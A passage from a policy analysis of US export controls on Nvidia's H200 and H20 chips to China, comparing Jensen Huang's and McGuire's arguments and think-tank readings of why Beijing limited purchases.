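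By contrast, Huang, as head of Nvidia, told the Associated Press that the United States had to protect national security but should also "go and compete". According to 凤凰网, he also complained that US restrictions had forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion. He had earlier described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire rejected that claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and the production figures support him.

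Huang's argument depends on Chinese developers switching to Huawei's software when they cannot buy from Nvidia, whether or not Chinese chips are already almost as good. Epoch AI was doubtful about Huawei's prospects but thought that feedback from Chinese laboratories could eventually make its software competitive. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese developers increased their use of open-source AI software much more than Americans did around major US export-control decisions. This supports Huang only indirectly, because the data show a correlation and the software was not specific to Huawei's chips.

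The two sides therefore worry about different periods. McGuire's argument is stronger for the next few years, because H200s would add computing power at once and Huawei could not make enough chips to replace them. Huang's concern is that Chinese developers might leave CUDA for good in the longer run. But H200 sales would protect Nvidia's position only if Chinese companies could rely on them, and Beijing was requiring or encouraging purchases of domestic chips. The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to keep doing so whatever Washington decided, which weakens Huang's argument more than McGuire's.

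### What each side inferred from Beijing's reluctance

Both sides in Washington also cited Beijing's refusals as evidence for their views. The Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that China's rejection of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. It reasoned that China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help, which meant officials were either bargaining or had misunderstood the shortage.

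*Trump administration gets H200 chip sales to China right and wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that supported selling the H200, argued instead that Beijing had told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips because it wanted them to buy Chinese ones, even if those were inferior. The American ban, it said, had therefore been "achieving exactly what China wanted". The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, which opposed the sales, said either motive was possible.

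The following year partly tested the bargaining explanation. If Beijing had rejected the H20 only to get something better, it should have let in the H200 once Washington licensed it, but it mostly did not. Defenders of this explanation can reply that Beijing was now holding out for Blackwell, which an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations had warned in December that China might demand. ITIF's explanation accounts more simply for the small deliveries, but it doesn't easily explain the January approval, since a government that only wanted to protect Huawei had no reason to approve 400,000 Nvidia chips.

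In Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, a Chinese commentator named Xiang came closest to predicting the outcome. Xiang expected Beijing to respond coldly to the H200 and perhaps allow "only a tiny amount of imports", because China neither trusted nor needed the chip. China did distrust the chip, but the high prices that sellers in mainland China were asking for H200s by October are hard to reconcile with a lack of need.
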